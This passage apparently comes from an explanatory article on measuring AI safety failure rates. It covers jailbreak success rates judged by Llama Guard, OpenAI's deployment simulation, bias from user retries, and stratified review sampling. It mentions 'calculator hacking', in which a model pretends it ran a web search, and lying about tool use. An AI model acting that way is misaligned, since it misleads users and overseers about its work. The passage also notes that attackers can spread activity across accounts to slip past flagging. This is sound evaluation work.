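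One study tested four automated attacks on five open models, using two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as graders. A prompt counted as a success only if every verdict from the grader was "harmful". Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For the PAIR attack, it fell from 96% to 80%.

Monteuuis and colleagues attribute this fall entirely to randomness in the grader, because the fall disappeared when they set the grader's temperature to zero. The design may guarantee that result. In one description of the method, the grader judges the same reply ten times, and a grader without randomness would give ten identical verdicts however the model behaves. Elsewhere, the paper describes the model writing new replies, in which case it would be surprising if the verdict never changed for any prompt. The experiment therefore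 seems to be better evidence about graders than about how often the attacks would work on replay.

The number of prompts is also unclear. The appendix gives 5,000 runs, but the main text mentions a set of ten prompts. Nearly all the published success rates are even percentages, which would fit ten prompts with five runs each. PAIR's fall from 96% to 80% would then amount to eight runs out of 50.

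Choosing prompts more strictly at the start produced more consistent attacks. When the attack accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts instead of one, the share of prompts that later passed the ten-verdict test rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. This is what we would expect from the table above, since ten failures in ten attempts are much better evidence of a weakness than one failure.

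Whether a prompt works ten times in a row is a poor measure of danger, though. A prompt that works half the time would succeed in all ten replays only about once in 1,000 sets of ten, yet an attacker using it needs just two attempts on average. Reporting how many of the replays worked is more informative.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for repeated replays. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. The replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

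### OpenAI's deployment simulation

A developer can avoid selecting prompts by their outcome if it replays a random sample of ordinary traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses this to forecast a new model's failure rates:

1. Pick user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
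2. Have the candidate model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and add any to the list.
4. Grade the replies with fixed instructions for each kind. The share of failures is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its 20 categories of misbehaviour range from sexual content to lying about the use of tools. It reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, such as 15 per 100,000 when the true rate was 10. OpenAI still included the method in its December overview, *How we measure alignment* (2026).

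Williams and colleagues compare the simulation with an older OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts, which replays production prompts that had caused failures. Among the 13 rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the older test did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the older test in 16.

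The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases that the simulation got right and the older test got wrong. Three of them concern extremism, where the older test found no failures by any of the models and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation got nine of ten cases right and the older test got seven. Missing the extremism failures is a real weakness of the older test, but one category is a narrow basis for a general comparison.

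Another possible forecast is that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but no better overall (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The first comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in those categories. A developer doesn't know before the release which categories will change that much.

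The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Reusing GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulation and the real service, and say that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. The simulation was more useful for discovering the problem, since a retrospective test showed that it would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, which introduced it.

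The forecasts may also provide little information about determined attackers. The data exclude Temporary Chats, conversations with attachments, accounts that don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, and software that uses the models through OpenAI's API, any of which an attacker might well prefer.

Outsiders can try a version of the method with public data. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations and had newer models rewrite the last reply in each. The resulting forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower failure rate in 64% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%.

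Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, report that the public data gave errors about 37 times larger for the six failure categories most connected with tool use and long tasks. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contains few long runs of attempts within a conversation.

### What retries do to the forecast

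A uniform sample of messages gives persistent users the same weight as the full log does, so replaying it on the same model reproduces the per-attempt rate. In the two-group example, where users give up after 20 attempts, the forecast would be 5.8%, although the average chance across goals is 25.5%. The check after release can't reveal this difference because it also counts messages, so it would measure 5.8% and the forecast would look accurate.

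Replaying the log on a different model adds another problem, because users sent most of the logged retries in response to the old model's refusals. If the new model complies sooner, users won't send some of those retries, and if it refuses more often, they will send retries that the old log doesn't contain. The table shows the forecast from the old log and the rate that would follow if the same users brought the same goals to the new model.

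| New model's chance of failure (easy goals, hard goals) | Forecast from replay | Rate after release | Users who ever succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 1% (same as old model) | 5.8% | 5.8% | 59.1% |
| 60%, 2% | 7.7% | 7.3% | 66.6% |
| 50%, 20% | 23.0% | 28.6% | 99.4% |
| 5%, 1% | 1.4% | 2.7% | 41.2% |

When the chance of success on hard goals rises to 20%, users with those goals need about five attempts on average, down from 18. Hard goals then make up less of the log than the replay assumes, so the forecast is too low. The forecast is also too low when the new model becomes much safer on easy goals. The old log has only 2,000 attempts at those goals because users succeeded so quickly, but they would make about 12,800 against the new model. The real rate would then be nearly twice the forecast, so the new model could seem disappointing even though it is an improvement.

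A replayed retry also includes the old model's earlier refusals. The candidate model processes these as its own replies, which may make it more likely to refuse again. Simulating several turns could reduce this problem, but Williams and colleagues tried it in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts.

They also replayed conversations from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4 to measure how much the change in traffic mattered. Because the model and the simulation were the same, any difference between the results comes from the conversations. The largest difference was a factor of about 2.5. The bigger forecasting errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the simulation's failure to match the real service.

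This is direct evidence that changes in traffic mattered less than the simulation's other faults, because GPT-5.4's own conversations include any retries its refusals caused. But a limit of 2.5 allows errors as large as those in the table, the worst of which is a factor of 1.9. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 also had similar failure rates in many categories, so their users may have had little reason to change how often they retried. And the rates cover all sampled users, most of whom were presumably not attacking the model. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

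The same study gives weak evidence that the mix of users matters. Failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when OpenAI released the next. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in users may not explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling only the most recent traffic, which would reduce errors from gradual changes in what people ask. The sample would still lack the retries that only the new model will provoke.

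### Reviewing flagged and unflagged messages

Random samples must be large to measure rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling for such cases. The analyst divides the messages into groups, samples more heavily from the groups where failures are likely, and then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

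Suppose an automatic filter flags 10,000 of a million messages because the replies look dangerous. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of the flagged messages and a random 1,000 of the others.

| | Messages | Reviewed | Failures found | Messages each review represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 990 | 990 |
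| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 301 | | 3,990 |

The estimated failure rate is 3,990 in a million, or 0.40%. Dividing the 301 failures by the 2,000 reviews gives 15%. This is far too high because half the reviews were of flagged messages, which make up only 1% of the traffic.

The weights 10 and 990 are one divided by a message's chance of entering the review. Statisticians call the result a Horvitz-Thompson estimate. In general, if π is each message's chance of selection and N is the total number of messages, the estimated rate is

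(sum of 1/π over the failures found) / N.

Because the developer sets these selection probabilities, the estimate is right on average even if the filter is inaccurate, as long as every message has some chance of being selected. A developer that reviews only flagged messages learns nothing about the failures its filter misses. Challenging Prompts has a similar gap because it replays only prompts that caused failures in the past.

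A quarter of the estimated failures come from the one failure that reviewers found among 1,000 unflagged messages. If they had found none, the estimate would be 0.30%, and if they had found two, it would be 0.50%. The 95% interval for the true failure rate among unflagged messages runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, or between 25 and 5,500 failures, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 0.85%. Uncertainty about the flagged messages adds less than 0.03 percentage points in either direction.

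One reviewer's mistake could therefore add or remove 990 estimated failures. If reviewers wrongly mark one good reply in 1,000 as a failure, they should expect about one such mistake among the unflagged messages, which is enough to account for the only failure they found there. Several people should check each failure with such a large weight.

The estimate of the overall failure rate is most precise when the number of reviews in each stratum is proportional to the stratum's size times √(p(1 − p)), where p is its failure rate. With the rates in the table, that means reviewing about 256 flagged messages and 1,744 unflagged ones, even though reviewers find more failures among flagged messages.

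| How reviewers divide 2,000 reviews | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|
| At random from all messages | 0.14 points |
| 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 0.10 points |
| 256 flagged, 1,744 unflagged | 0.08 points |

Stratifying helps only modestly here because the filter misses a quarter of the failures. A better filter would leave fewer failures among the unflagged messages, but the developer would need many reviews to show this. If reviewers find no failures in 1,000 unflagged messages, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 0.3% by the rule of three, or nearly 3,000 failures. Lowering that limit to 300 failures would take about 10,000 reviews.

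Instead of using two strata, a developer could use the filter's score to set each message's chance of selection, which is called importance sampling. This can be very efficient if the score is good. But suppose the filter scores a harmful reply so low that its chance of selection is one in 100,000. If that reply enters the sample, it will count as 100,000 failures. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) warns that extreme weights like this make estimates unstable, and proposes combining the two methods by using scores to choose messages within each stratum. The strata limit the damage from a badly calibrated score.

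OpenAI is also developing ways to choose messages for review, including LASER, which it describes as combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluations. Data chosen this way can reveal failures that a random sample would miss, but the share of failures in it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary traffic unless the analyst knows each item's chance of selection and weights the items accordingly.

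### Sampling users or goals

The 0.40% is still a per-message rate, so heavy users influence it more. To estimate a per-user rate instead, the developer has to sample users at random before removing any account names that link their messages.

Reviewers can measure the failure rate on first attempts by grading only the first attempt at each goal. To measure the share of users who ever got a failure, they must grade every response each sampled user received.

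Sampling goals is harder because logs don't label them. Reviewers can first sample 1,000 users and group their requests into goals by hand, which would be impossible for a whole log. They can then treat each goal as one observation if very active users should count for more, or pick one goal per user if not.

As described earlier, giving each user equal weight inflates the failure rate in the two-group log to 36.4% when the analyst grades the logged replies. If the analyst instead picks users at random, sends one of each user's prompts to the model again and grades only the new replies, the average failure rate is 25.5%, which is correct. Replay avoids the inflation because the new reply has no influence on when the user stopped.

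This works because every attempt at a goal in that example has the same chance of failure. Real users change their wording, and if they stop as soon as the model fails, their last prompt will cause failures more often on replay than their earlier ones. The WildChat version of deployment simulation may have this problem. It counts each conversation once, which stops long conversations from dominating, but it always replays the last message. Replaying each user's first prompt avoids selecting a prompt for its success, although that prompt may only be a probe.

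The developer can also replay each first prompt five times, whatever the user did next. In the two-group example, 50.9% of goals would have at least one failure, which is the true ASR@5, without a Kaplan-Meier correction. But this only measures success for an attacker who sends the same text five times. To include the effect of rewording, testers would have to continue the conversation themselves, and their skill would affect the result.

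A random sample of users will often miss the most persistent attackers. If 100 of a million users are determined attackers, a sample of 1,000 users will include none of them about 90% of the time. The developer can put users with many flagged messages in their own stratum, review all of them with a weight of one, and sample the rest. This gives an estimate for the whole population and a separate one for the heavily flagged users, whose failures may call for a different response. An attacker who spreads the same activity over many accounts may have too few flagged messages on each to be placed in that stratum.
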